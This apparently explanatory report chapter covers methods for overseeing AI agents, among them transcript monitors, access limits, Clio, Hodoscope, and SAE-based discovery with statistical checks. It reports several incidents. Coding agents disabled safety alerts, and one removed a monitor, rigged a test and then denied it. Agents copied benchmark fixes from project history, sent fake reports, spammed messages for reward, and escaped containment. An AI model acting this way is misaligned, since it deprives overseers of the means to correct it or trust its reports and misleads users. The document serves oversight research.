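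But if only a fifth of the bad transcripts involved the network, dismissing alerts whenever the network log looked normal would throw away about four fifths of the real cases. When an agent in Zhang and colleagues' tests sent a fake return label, a mail log would have shown only an ordinary, permitted email. An overseer would have needed the transcript to see that the agent's claim didn't match the contents of the file. An overseer should therefore let a suspicious log entry strengthen an alert, but shouldn't dismiss an alert because the network log looks normal.

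Two cases at OpenAI show another weakness of transcript monitors: agents may be able to change them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes an agent that was told not to post anything in Slack, a workplace messaging service, while searching it. The agent decided that this instruction also covered automatic safety alerts, and its subagent then emptied the lists of people who received them. The monitor continued to record its findings, but no alert reached a person.

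In the other case, an agent copying some code removed the monitor that came with it and replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required there to be none. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent denied it. OpenAI did not give either case its highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and its systems did not stop either run automatically.

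Denying the agent permission to edit the alert lists would have fixed the first case. The monitor was already producing findings, but nobody received them, so a better probe or reviewer would not have helped. A record of changes to the monitoring code, stored where the agents could not alter it, would have shown what both agents did. Network logs would have been less useful, since both were doing ordinary engineering work. OpenAI has since instructed the reviewer of Codex's actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. The company still has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour, and plans to examine the models' activations as part of its search for one.

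Access limits can fail too. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company strengthened its containment and then used its strongest models to attack it. The models' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. The September model also got past an access limit, and the monitors caught it afterwards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the Hugging Face incident that developers should not rely on isolation alone, although it argues that the responsible approach for now is to train frontier models without live internet access.

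For actions an agent never needs to take, an access limit with an independent log is more dependable than a judgement about its transcript. Such limits are well suited to training because a developer can often replace the internet with an offline copy of what the model needs. A coding agent at work may have to download software, read private files and change live systems, and each permission it receives allows a class of actions that a simple rule can no longer control. If it has permission to delete files, the log will show that it deleted some, but someone still has to read its instructions to check whether it deleted the right ones.

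## Finding behaviour nobody thought to look for

Every check described so far depends on somebody deciding in advance what counts as a problem. A probe needs examples of the behaviour, and a language-model reviewer needs a description of it. A broad description, such as "anything the user would object to", can cover behaviour nobody anticipated, but the reviewer still has to recognise that behaviour as a problem.

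*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real software. Some agents ran `git log`, a command that lists a project's changes, and copied the official fix from its output. When the researchers showed one of these actions to Claude Opus 4.6, it called the command a routine step in an investigation. It recognised the problem only after they gave it the report that described the exploit.

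More detailed instructions can narrow what a reviewer looks for. The same researchers added six real examples to a prompt that already asked for signs of cheating on impossible coding tasks. At a false-positive rate of 5%, GPT-4.1's recall rose from 36% to 44%, but recall for GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger reviewer, fell from 86% to 58%. They suspect the examples made the stronger model focus on particular tricks.

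The alternative is to arrange all the transcripts so that unusual groups or differences stand out, and let people decide which are problems.

### Summarising and clustering conversations

Anthropic built an early system of this kind, Clio, to study how people used its chatbot (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model answers a short question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Another model turns each answer into an embedding. The *k*-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into *k* groups. It starts with *k* points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

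A language model reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary for it. Clio then arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from a few dozen broad headings and work down to thousands of narrow ones. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each. Agent transcripts would cost more because they are much longer than chats.

To test accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right broad heading, compared with 5% for guessing. The 5% rate implies about 20 headings with roughly a thousand chats each, so the test shows that Clio can sort common topics, but it provides little evidence about whether Clio would put a dozen odd conversations in their own group.

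Clio's best results for safety came from patterns across many conversations. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them.

The team also used the clusters to look for mistakes in its safety classifiers. It asked a model to rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for clusters where the ratings and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. An overseer could check a probe in the same way, by comparing how often the probe and a reviewer flag transcripts in each cluster.

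Clio has two weaknesses that matter for agents. Tamkin and colleagues say that it is no use for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it only identifies patterns that recur across conversations. The clusters can also only reflect what the model was asked to record about each transcript. If it records only the task, an agent that did the task honestly and one that faked the result will be in the same cluster.

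*TraceDance* (2026), a later paper on agents, illustrates the second weakness. It follows Clio's method on 10,000 sessions from each of two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw. A language model described each session's subject area in one phrase and its type of task in another, and *k*-means sorted each set of phrases into 20 clusters. The clusters describe what people asked the agents to do. The bad behaviours that *TraceDance* turns into tests, such as blaming the environment for the agent's own mistakes, came from a catalogue the researchers had defined beforehand.

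### Starting from the user's reaction

A user's reply can reveal a mistake that nobody would have noticed in the model's answer. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searched for such replies. Reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations and looked for places where the user's mood got worse. They then considered whether ChatGPT had caused this, quoted the evidence and rated the severity from 0 to 7. A final step clustered the diagnoses to find common themes.

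In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows without asking for confirmation or making a backup. The fault became clear when the user ran the code and reported that all the data was gone. In another case, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, gave delivery times, and admitted hours later that it couldn't do the work.

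Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's rules for its models. That makes the signal useful for finding new kinds of problem, but it would be a poor screen. Suppose 5% of conversations contain a drop in mood, and violations are twice as common in those. Their share of all violations is

(0.05 × 2) ÷ (0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) = 9.5%,

so more than 90% of violations would be in conversations that the method never examined.

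The diagnoses also reproduced differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 that users had already noticed, such as GPT-5's cooler tone. This is a reasonable check that the method works, but it doesn't show that the method can find anything new. In a separate test, stronger reasoning models found more of the real problems with fewer false alarms. GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1, so newer models may well improve further.

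Agents often work with nobody watching who could react. A user may also be pleased with a false report, like the one who received the fake return label in Zhang and colleagues' tests. An overseer could look for later signs of trouble instead, such as a person undoing the agent's changes or asking it to repeat a task. Like a drop in a user's mood, these signs would provide information that was not available when the agent acted.

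### Grouping actions by similarity

Clustering is cheaper if no language model has to summarise each item first. An embedding model can process the raw text directly and produce what researchers call a dense embedding, in which nearly all of the several thousand numbers are nonzero. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (|*u*| |*v*|).

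A similarity score near 1 means the model treats two texts as similar. But people can't interpret the individual numbers in a dense embedding, so the score doesn't show what the texts have in common. Someone has to read examples from a cluster to find out.

Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, describes a system that the company Rival built to analyse its own agents this way. It splits each transcript into steps, embeds every step and clusters them with *k*-means. A language model names each cluster after reading only a small sample from it. Users can also search the full text for exact phrases, such as an error message. Dar acknowledges that long steps are hard to cluster because they may contain code unrelated to the behaviour of interest. An old set of clusters may also fit new behaviour badly.

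Hodoscope deals with the irrelevant detail by summarising each tool call before embedding it. A language model writes about ten words on what the agent did and ten on why, leaving out the names of files and projects. Two agents that search for a function in different projects should then get nearly the same summary. The software places the summaries on a two-dimensional map and estimates how densely each group of agents fills each part of it. For group *g* at point *p*, it calculates

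Δ(*p*) = density of *g* at *p* − average density of the other groups at *p*.

A high value means an action is more common in that group than in the others. The groups might be different models on the same task, or one model on two kinds of task.

The method uncovered a new fault in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that its designers have removed. MiniMax-M2.5 had an unusual cluster of commands for reading a project's history. The history still contained the removed code, and the model was copying it. After the maintainers fixed the fault, the model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and four other models lost more than 12 percentage points each. As with Docent's missing software packages, the effect of the fix was strong evidence that the finding was right.

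Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a person would have to read before reaching a clear case of cheating. The table gives the averages over ten runs for the full method, two reduced versions and a random order.

| Benchmark | Full method | Without comparing groups | Without summaries | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 8 | 91 |
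| SWE-bench | 3 | 4 | 31 | 29 |

The full method needed 6 to 23 times less reading than going in random order. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where cheating made up 1.1% of the actions. On the other two benchmarks, the cheating formed a dense enough cluster to find without a comparison. On SWE-bench, the method did no better than random order when it was run without summaries.

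These problems were fairly common. In the SWE-bench data, 79 of the suspect model's 4,006 actions involved `git log`. Misconduct in a single run might not form a visible cluster, and misconduct that is equally common in every group produces no difference to highlight. The map doesn't distinguish cheating from a harmless change of style, so a person has to read the highlighted actions.

### Turning text into a list of concepts

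SAE features could supply the explanation that dense embeddings lack. An SAE's decoder tries to rebuild a token's activation *x* from the list of its feature values, *a*:

*x̂* = *W*𝒹*a* + *b*𝒹.

Here *x̂* is the rebuilt activation. In the basic design, training minimises

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ × (sum of the entries of *a*).

The two terms are the reconstruction error and the penalty on active features. A larger λ makes the SAE use fewer features. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest feature activations.

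Each column of *W*𝒹 is the direction in activation space that belongs to one feature. If only features 7 and 42 are active on a token, with strengths of 3 and 0.5, then

*x̂* = *b*𝒹 + 3*d*₇ + 0.5*d*₄₂,

where *d*₇ and *d*₄₂ are the two columns. The SAE therefore describes an activation made of thousands of numbers as a mixture of a few directions. It can do this economically only if the directions match things that recur in text, which is why many of them correspond to recognisable concepts.

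*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses these features to analyse collections of text. The reader model was Llama 3.3 70B, with a 65,536-feature SAE from Goodfire on layer 50. A language model labels each feature by comparing ten passages where the feature is active with ten where it isn't, and naming the property that separates them.

To describe a whole text, they take each feature's highest value over all its tokens:

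*v*ᵢ = max over tokens *t* of *a*ᵢ(*t*).

If the feature for dogs has values of 0, 4.1, 0.3 and 0 on four tokens, its entry for the text is 4.1. Every position in the resulting embedding has a label. An analyst who only wants to know which concepts are present can replace every positive entry with 1.

### Comparing two sets of transcripts

The most useful application for an overseer is probably comparing sets of texts, such as transcripts from two versions of an agent. For each feature, the analyst calculates the share of texts in each set where the feature is active on at least one token, then subtracts one share from the other. Suppose an overseer has 1,000 short transcripts from an agent before an update and 1,000 from the same tasks afterwards. The table shows four of the features.

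| Feature label | Active before | Active after | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologising to a user | 310 | 322 | +1.2 |
| Running software tests | 780 | 640 | −14.0 |
| Looking up earlier versions of a file | 22 | 96 | +7.4 |
| References to Napoleon | 3 | 2 | −0.1 |

The change in apologies is smaller than its standard error of about two points, so it could easily be chance. The rise in looking up earlier versions is about seven times its standard error. Together with the fall in testing, it might mean that the updated agent copies old solutions instead of writing and checking its own, or that it has learned a sensible habit. The overseer can now read the marked passages in those 96 transcripts without having thought of the behaviour beforehand.

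With so many features, some large differences will appear by chance. Even if the update had changed nothing, about 160 of the 60,000 features (0.27%) would differ by more than three standard errors. Jiang and colleagues relabel the 200 features with the largest differences, ask a language model to turn them into at most ten hypotheses, and have another model check each hypothesis against every text.

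They compared this procedure with two others in which a language model, mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the matching answers from each set and listed the differences. One method then summarised the lists, and the other clustered them. On average, the SAE hypotheses described larger verified differences and took fewer tokens to generate.

| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summaries | Language model, clusters |
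|---|---|---|---|
| One frontier model against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| A fine-tuned model against its original | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Answers with and without a notice about evaluation or deployment | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

Jiang and colleagues summarise this as a two- to eightfold saving in tokens. The saving is largest when there are many sets to compare, because the reader model processes each answer once and the analyst can reuse the resulting features, while the language model has to reread the answers for each comparison. The counts combine tokens from models with different prices, so the saving in money could be larger or smaller.

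Both the SAE and the clustering method found that Grok-4 offered further help more often than any other model, by about 46 percentage points. Only the SAE found corrupted characters in GPT-OSS-120B's answers, where they were 35 points more common than in those of the model with the next-highest rate. A language model asked to describe differences in style and reasoning may overlook a garbled symbol.

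The SAE did not outperform language models in every test. On film descriptions with known genres, asking GPT-5 for the main difference scored 0.90 for similarity to the right answer, compared with 0.75 for the SAE. When there were only two sets to compare, the language models' hypotheses together covered about as many of the distinctive answers as the SAE's, or slightly more. The models in these baselines are also more than a year old.

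### Correlations, clusters and searches

Some problems consist of two ordinary things that shouldn't go together. To find them, Jiang and colleagues measure how much more often two features occur in the same text than they would by chance. Their measure is normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln[*P*(*i*, *j*) ÷ (*P*(*i*) × *P*(*j*))] ÷ −ln *P*(*i*, *j*).

Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that only ever occur together. Suppose 10 texts in 1,000 are in Croatian, 30 contain emojis, and all the Croatian texts are among those 30. Then NPMI is ln(0.01 ÷ 0.0003) ÷ −ln 0.01 = 3.51 ÷ 4.61, or 0.76. Pairs such as "dog" and "pet" also score high, so the researchers keep only pairs whose labels have different meanings.

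To test the SAE method, researchers planted 10 artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some were in Croatian and full of emojis, some explained baseball in slang, and some argued for conservative economics in academic prose. The SAE method recovered these combinations of traits. A language model that read all 1,000 texts at once found them in some runs and missed them in others, even when only the order of the texts changed.

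In a larger test, the researchers divided 10,000 texts into ten batches. When planted texts made up 1% of the total, the language model found the baseball pattern in all ten batches but the Croatian pattern in only one. When they made up 0.2%, it found neither pattern.

The test was easier than real oversight because the researchers used keywords to pick out the feature pairs that matched the patterns they had planted. With about 60,000 features, there are nearly two billion possible pairs, and an overseer would have to recognise the important ones in a long list. A smaller SAE with about 16,000 features recovered none of the patterns, probably because it often lacked a suitable feature, such as one for Croatian.

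A case with real data is more persuasive. In 10,000 examples from the training data of Tulu-3, an open language model, features for mathematics in the question correlated with a feature for hope in the answer, because many of the solutions included the sentence "I hope it is correct". The researchers gave Tulu-3 new mathematics problems and found that it had learned to write the sentence, which it sometimes also did on programming questions. The language-model baseline had not found the pattern.

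SAE features also let an analyst choose which property to cluster texts by. Dense embeddings grouped solutions to school mathematics problems into clusters about money, time and counting objects. Jiang and colleagues instead used only the 500 features with labels closest to "step by step reasoning", and measured the overlap between two solutions as the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. The new clusters separated solutions that listed steps in order from those that explained each step with words like "since". An overseer could use the same approach to group agents by how they respond to a refusal, whatever their task. However, the method failed to recover known categories of emotion in social media posts, so the chosen features don't always produce the intended groups.

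Once somebody has found one case of a behaviour, it becomes important to search for more. When the query described a model "stuck in a repetitive loop", a search with dense embeddings returned a text about loops, while the SAE search returned a text that repeated itself. Across six collections, SAE searches generally matched or beat the alternatives, and combining them with the best dense method worked better than either alone. Results varied a lot between individual searches. The SAE did much better at finding stories about time travel, but much worse at finding biology abstracts that reported a failed experiment.

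### From short texts to agents' transcripts

All the texts in these experiments were shorter than 2,048 tokens, the limit of the software that supplied the features. A 50,000-token transcript would have to be split into at least 25 pieces, and the reader model would not connect a refusal in one piece with a workaround in another.

Applying the method to a whole transcript at once would cause the same problem that probes have with the maximum rule. A feature that activates by mistake on one token in 10,000 would appear in more than 99% of harmless transcripts of that length. Applying the method to single steps, as Taxi and Hodoscope do, would avoid this, but the overseer would still need another way to find misconduct that spans several steps.

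The dictionary may also lack the concepts that matter most. Only 61,521 of its 65,536 features had labels available. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because Goodfire removed many features for harmful concepts, but an overseer looking for deception or cyberattacks would want those features. Goodfire also trained the SAE on chatbot conversations, which contain few of the commands and error messages that fill an agent's transcript.

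Even a correctly labelled feature may miss cases. In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive in some cases that fit its label because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for deleting files might not activate when an agent deletes a database, because a separate database feature does. The count for deleting files would then be too low, and a change in the agent's behaviour could go unnoticed.

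Like anything else based on a reader model, these features also can't recover a motive that the agent left out of its transcript.

### Poor detectors can still be good for discovery

In 2025 several researchers found SAEs disappointing as detectors. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested classifiers built on SAE features in difficult conditions, such as having few examples or many wrong labels. These classifiers sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding SAE features to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also found that SAE features were worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests unlike those in the training data. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

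One feature in the first study seemed to predict whether a person or an AI had written a text. Jiang and colleagues report that it was mainly active on full stops and other punctuation, so it might well fail on a different collection of texts. Tatsat and Shater found that raw activations gave better predictions than SAE features, which also suggests caution in using SAE features for prediction.

These results make sense because a probe trained on labelled examples can use any information in the activations. An SAE discards some of that information when it compresses the activations, and it may split one concept across several features. There is little reason to prefer an SAE for a known problem with enough labelled examples.

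Discovery is a different task because there are no labels to train a probe on. An error-prone feature can also reveal a difference between two collections if it makes the same errors in both. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 12% of an updated agent's transcripts, up from 2%, and a feature has a recall of 40% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The expected difference in how often the feature is active is

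(recall − false-positive rate) × (change in base rate) = 0.35 × 0.10 = 3.5 percentage points.

With several thousand transcripts in each set, the difference would stand out. Used as a detector, the feature would miss 60% of the cases, and nearly half of its flags on the updated agent would be wrong. But the overseer only needs to notice the difference and read some examples. They can then write a prompt or train a probe to find the remaining cases.

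This doesn't work for rare misconduct. By the same formula, if the behaviour rose from nothing to one transcript in a thousand, the feature's frequency would change by 0.035 percentage points, or about one transcript in 3,000, which ordinary variation would hide. Clio and Hodoscope have the same weakness, so none of them offers much protection against a single disastrous run.

For more common problems, the main alternatives to SAEs are text-only discovery methods, since ordinary probes can't find unanticipated behaviour. Jiang and colleagues' SAE method outperformed language models on several tests with short texts, but they did not compare it with a method like Hodoscope, which found a real exploit in agents' actions without using activations. Zhong and colleagues did not test SAE features either. Hodoscope needs a language model to summarise every action, while an SAE needs a reader model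 to process every token, so it isn't clear which would cost less to run on the same transcripts. The Diplomacy study did apply SAE features to long agent transcripts, and it also tested whether people could use the findings.

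## Checking whether a discovered pattern is real and useful

Discovery methods produce descriptions, such as "the agent refers to Napoleon more often as training goes on". A description can be clear and interesting but wrong, because the label may not fit most of the passages where the feature is active, or the increase may be due to chance. Even a correct description may not help someone who has to judge transcripts.

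*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an idea of how often a convincing label fails a second test. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers of each of two small language models. They matched each feature to the word that became most overrepresented as the next word when the feature was active. Their threshold for a match was four times the word's usual frequency, and none of 16 fake features, such as random directions, reached it. They then removed the most strongly matched real features one at a time to see whether the model got worse at predicting the matched word in particular. It did for 45% of 405 features, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The labels carried real information, but the test did not support more than half of them. Some of those may still be correct, because removing one feature can have an effect too small to measure.

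An overseer also needs to know whether a description is useful. Yan and colleagues tested this in their Diplomacy study, and the answer depended heavily on how they measured usefulness.

### How the Diplomacy study produced its hypotheses

The researchers trained Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy in two runs, one of which kept improving while the other stalled. Each run had 25 batches of 128 games, giving 6,400 transcripts across both runs. The agent earned one point for each supply centre it gained (a territory that supports an army or fleet) and 0.02 points for each message it sent during movement phases. For the main analysis, the researchers searched 900 transcripts from the successful run, 36 from each batch, for behaviour that changed during training.

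Their SAE pipeline used only the tokens that the agent had written. They added up each feature's activations over a transcript, then measured how closely the totals followed the batch number, mainly with Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* items without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. If a feature's totals in five successive batches are 2, 5, 4, 9 and 12, only the second and third are out of order. Then Σ*d*² = 2, and ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. One drawback of adding up activations is that longer transcripts have higher totals for almost everything. About 60% of the features rose with training, and part of that rise may only mean that the agent wrote more, as the message bonus encouraged it to do.

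A language model labelled the most strongly correlated features and rated how interesting they were. A model then grouped related features into broader hypotheses, a step Yan and colleagues call Meta-Autointerp. For example, it combined four features, including ones for "empire" and royal titles, into the hypothesis that the agent increasingly adopted an imperial persona. The agent was playing France, which probably explains the references to Napoleon.

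The rival pipeline used summaries instead of activations. Gemini 2.5 Flash cut each transcript from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then condensed each batch's 36 summaries into one summary of 10,000 tokens. This shrank each batch's 1.8 million tokens by a factor of 180. Claude Opus 4.5 then read the 50 batch summaries and proposed 14 hypotheses. Summaries this compressed could still include a long campaign against Germany, but they would probably omit a habit of writing "Wait" in the middle of a thought. Consistent with this, the summaries led to hypotheses about alliances, aggression and tool errors, while the SAE led to hypotheses about royal titles, ultimatums and self-correction.

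### Seeming helpful and being helpful

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced each. They judged whether a hypothesis was clear enough to apply to new examples and whether it was helpful, meaning that they would want to explore it further. In a second test, language models chose which of two short extracts came from later in training, first without a hypothesis and then with one. Volunteers later did the same task. The last column of the table averages the published results for the individual hypotheses.

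| Source of the hypotheses | Helpful, according to experts | Clear, according to experts | Significantly helped language-model judges | Average change in volunteers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 (21%) | −17 points |
| Grouped SAE features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 (90%) | +9 points |
| Single SAE features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 (45%) | not tested |

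The experts rated the summaries highest, but the summaries did worst in both practical tests. The summaries' lead over the grouped features in helpfulness was smaller than its standard error, so the experts may not have actually preferred them. Still, nothing in the ratings suggested that most of the summaries' hypotheses would fail.

An overseer could collect such ratings automatically, because the labelling model's own scores matched the experts' view of helpfulness for 95% of the grouped hypotheses. But automation would only make it easier to measure the wrong thing. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had already warned, in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, that subjective ratings can mislead when evaluating explainable AI in general. Ratings are still part of the case for SAEs. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, cites a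 method whose hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those of competing methods and also seemed more helpful to raters.

### What the language-model judges saw

For each hypothesis, three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast) compared 50 pairs of extracts, each with one extract from the first five batches and one from the last five. A hypothesis passed if it significantly raised accuracy under McNemar's test, which uses only the answers that changed. For example, if a model goes from wrong to right on 18 pairs and from right to wrong on four, its accuracy rises by (18 − 4) ÷ 50, or 28 percentage points. If the hypothesis had no effect, each of the 22 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 0.4% of the time.

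The way the researchers chose the extracts is a bigger concern than the statistics. For a behaviour that supposedly increased, the late extract came from a passage where the feature was active, while the early extract was random. A judge who knows that references to Napoleon increase can simply pick the extract that mentions him. Let *e* and *l* be the shares of early and late extracts that contain the behaviour, and assume that the judge always recognises it and guesses when it can't tell the extracts apart. Then

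accuracy with a chosen late extract = 1 − *e* ÷ 2,

accuracy with two random extracts = ½ + (*l* − *e*) ÷ 2.

| Behaviour in early extracts | Behaviour in late extracts | Accuracy, late extract chosen | Accuracy, both random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 99% | 50% |
| 2% | 10% | 99% | 54% |
| 2% | 50% | 99% | 74% |

The first formula doesn't contain *l*, so a behaviour that never changed would pass the test as easily as one that became 25 times as common. The test therefore mainly shows that a reader can recognise the behaviour from its description, which is useful because many descriptions fail even this test. The evidence that the behaviour changed during training comes from the correlations.

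Yan and colleagues also ran the test with two random extracts. The average gain fell from 8.0 to 7.0 points for single features and stayed at 8.3 for summaries, so choosing the extracts made little difference to either group. However, the published comparison leaves out the grouped features, which produced the 90% result. The averages also show that summaries helped the judges about as much as single features did, although fewer summaries reached significance.

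The short extracts probably put the summaries at a disadvantage. Each extract was 250 tokens, or half a percent of a transcript. One hypothesis from the summaries was that the agent increasingly proposed peace immediately before attacking. A judge needs to see both the proposal and the attack to recognise this pattern, but can recognise a royal title from two or three words.

The instructions also differed. The grouping prompt asked for specific words and phrases, and for descriptions precise enough to tell early extracts from late ones, while the summary prompt asked only for a concise description. Some of the grouped features' advantage may therefore come from better-written hypotheses. The researchers did rule out the possibility that grouping worked only because they had removed the uninteresting features first. Filtering improved the single features but didn't bring them level with the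 groups, and the groups did about as well without filtering.

None of the published examples of single features or summaries is statistically significant, so a reader can't tell which ones passed. One feature has a gain of 35 points and a *p*-value of 0.071. A gain that large over 50 pairs would be significant whatever the individual answers were, so the calculation must have used fewer pairs or a different method.

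### When people tried the same task

In the second user study, 32 volunteers gave 277 answers about 18 hypotheses, 12 from grouped SAE features and 6 from summaries. Without a hypothesis, they were right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. The table shows some of the best and worst results.

| Hypothesis about how the agent changed | Source | Accuracy with the hypothesis | Change in points |
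|---|---|---|---|
| Divided the map into "my" and "your" territory more | SAE | 100% | +52 |
| Concentrated more on attacking Germany | Summaries | 89% | +41 |
| Adopted an imperial persona more | SAE | 83% | +35 |
| Proposed more formal non-aggression pacts | SAE | 33% | −15 |
| Used peace proposals to hide attacks more | Summaries | 25% | −23 |
| Used foreign languages more | SAE | 20% | −28 |
| Struggled less with the tool for submitting orders | Summaries | 0% | −48 |

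Ten of the 18 hypotheses lowered accuracy, including five of the six from summaries. The average change across all 18 was less than one point.

The results for individual hypotheses are very uncertain. If about half of the answers came with a hypothesis, each hypothesis had around eight answers, and the standard error of its accuracy was √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 8), or 18 points. Changes of up to 35 points in either direction could easily be chance. The researchers showed people the same pairs with and without the hypothesis, but they measured every published change against the overall baseline of 48%. If the pairs about "my" and "your" territory happened to be easy, that would explain part of the 52-point gain. The study is reasonable evidence that a well-rated hypothesis often fails to help people, but weak evidence about which hypotheses do harm.

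If people are already guessing, a useless hypothesis should leave their accuracy near 50%, so uselessness alone doesn't explain accuracy well below that. The low accuracy could be due to chance. People may also have applied some hypotheses backwards, since all three that described a decline had an accuracy of 25% or less. A trend can also be true on average but wrong for a particular pair. For example, someone who knows that tool errors declined will tend to place any extract with an error early, even if it comes from a late game.

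The hypothesis about foreign languages raised the language models' accuracy by 34 points but lowered the volunteers' by 28. Yan and colleagues found that several of the volunteers' pairs contained no foreign language. An overseer would have the same difficulty with any behaviour absent from most passages, so a hypothesis that helps a language model may not help a person.

### A reward hack, an early warning and a better prompt

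The study's most useful finding for oversight came when the researchers investigated a feature by hand. The feature was active when the agent sent duplicate messages, a simple way to exploit the message bonus, which made fifty messages worth as much as a supply centre. The researchers noticed that the agent had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A keyword search confirmed both patterns.

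In the conference version of the abstract, Yan and colleagues describe this as rewarded behaviour generalising to similar but unrewarded actions. The evidence for the duplicates is good, but the explanation is less certain because it rests on one run. Training another agent without the message bonus would test the explanation. A program that counts repeated text could have found the duplicates without an SAE, if someone had thought to run it.

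The SAE also gave an early warning about the run that stalled. From batch 6, a classifier using 20 features could tell the two runs' transcripts apart with an AUROC of at least 0.8, although their rewards did not diverge until batch 9. The difference came from one feature, which was active when the agent correctly used the tool that ends a phase of the game. Only the successful run had learned to do this. The feature led the researchers to a specific fault before the rewards diverged, but counting successful calls to that tool would probably have revealed it just as early. The comparison also covered only one good run and one bad one, so it doesn't show whether the same signal would predict failure in another run.

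The researchers then put ten of the hypotheses into the prompt of an untrained Qwen3 agent playing France, with three examples of each. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, or by 14.2%. They report ten games with the new prompt and ten without, a *t* statistic of 2.91 and a *p*-value of 0.006. If the published spreads of 8.06 and 2.24 are standard deviations, then with *n* games in each group

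*t* = 5.45 ÷ √((8.06² + 2.24²) ÷ *n*).

This gives 2.91 for 20 games in each group, but only 2.06 for ten. With ten, the *p*-value would be between 0.05 and 0.07, so the gain would be suggestive but not quite significant.

Even if the gain is real, the SAE may not have caused it. The paper attributes all ten hypotheses to the SAE pipeline, but the last two, on opposing Germany and taking risks, closely match hypotheses from the summaries. The prompt also contained 30 passages from transcripts, which might have helped regardless of the hypotheses they were listed under. Some of the passages don't fit their hypotheses. One example of calculated risk-taking recommends that the agent "secure safe moves, avoid early conflict". A fairer comparison would have included a second group with a prompt of the same length, containing the hypotheses from the summaries and examples chosen for them.

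### A procedure for checking a pattern

An overseer can avoid most of these problems by deciding how to test a pattern before looking for one. The first step is to set aside some transcripts for testing. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used 60% of its data to train the SAEs, 20% to label the features and 20% to test them. An overseer with a ready-made SAE needs only two sets of transcripts, one for finding patterns and one for testing them.

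Setting aside whole training runs or weeks of use for testing is safer than setting aside random transcripts. The 36 Diplomacy transcripts in each batch came from nearly the same version of the agent, so a quirk of that version could appear in all of them. Randomly chosen test transcripts would contain the same quirk and seem to confirm that it was a general pattern. Testing whether a behaviour normally develops in training requires at least one more training run.

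Setting transcripts aside also makes it easier to correct for the number of features tested. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that without this correction, most features that seem to track a property such as sentiment may be false positives. If the overseer picks 20 hypotheses from the first part of the data and tests only those on the second, the correction has to cover 20 tests instead of one for each of the SAE's 262,000 features.

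The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a common way to do this. The overseer sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

*p*₍ₖ₎ ≤ *k* × *q* ÷ *m*,

and accepts the first *k* hypotheses. If the tests are independent, an average of at most a share *q* of the accepted hypotheses will be false. Take 20 hypotheses, a *q* of 10%, and smallest *p*-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030, with the rest above 0.1. The limits for the first five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. The overseer accepts four hypotheses and rejects the fifth, which would have passed the usual threshold of 0.05. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, combine both safeguards. They select features on 7,063 prompts using this procedure and measure their effects on a separate 1,755.

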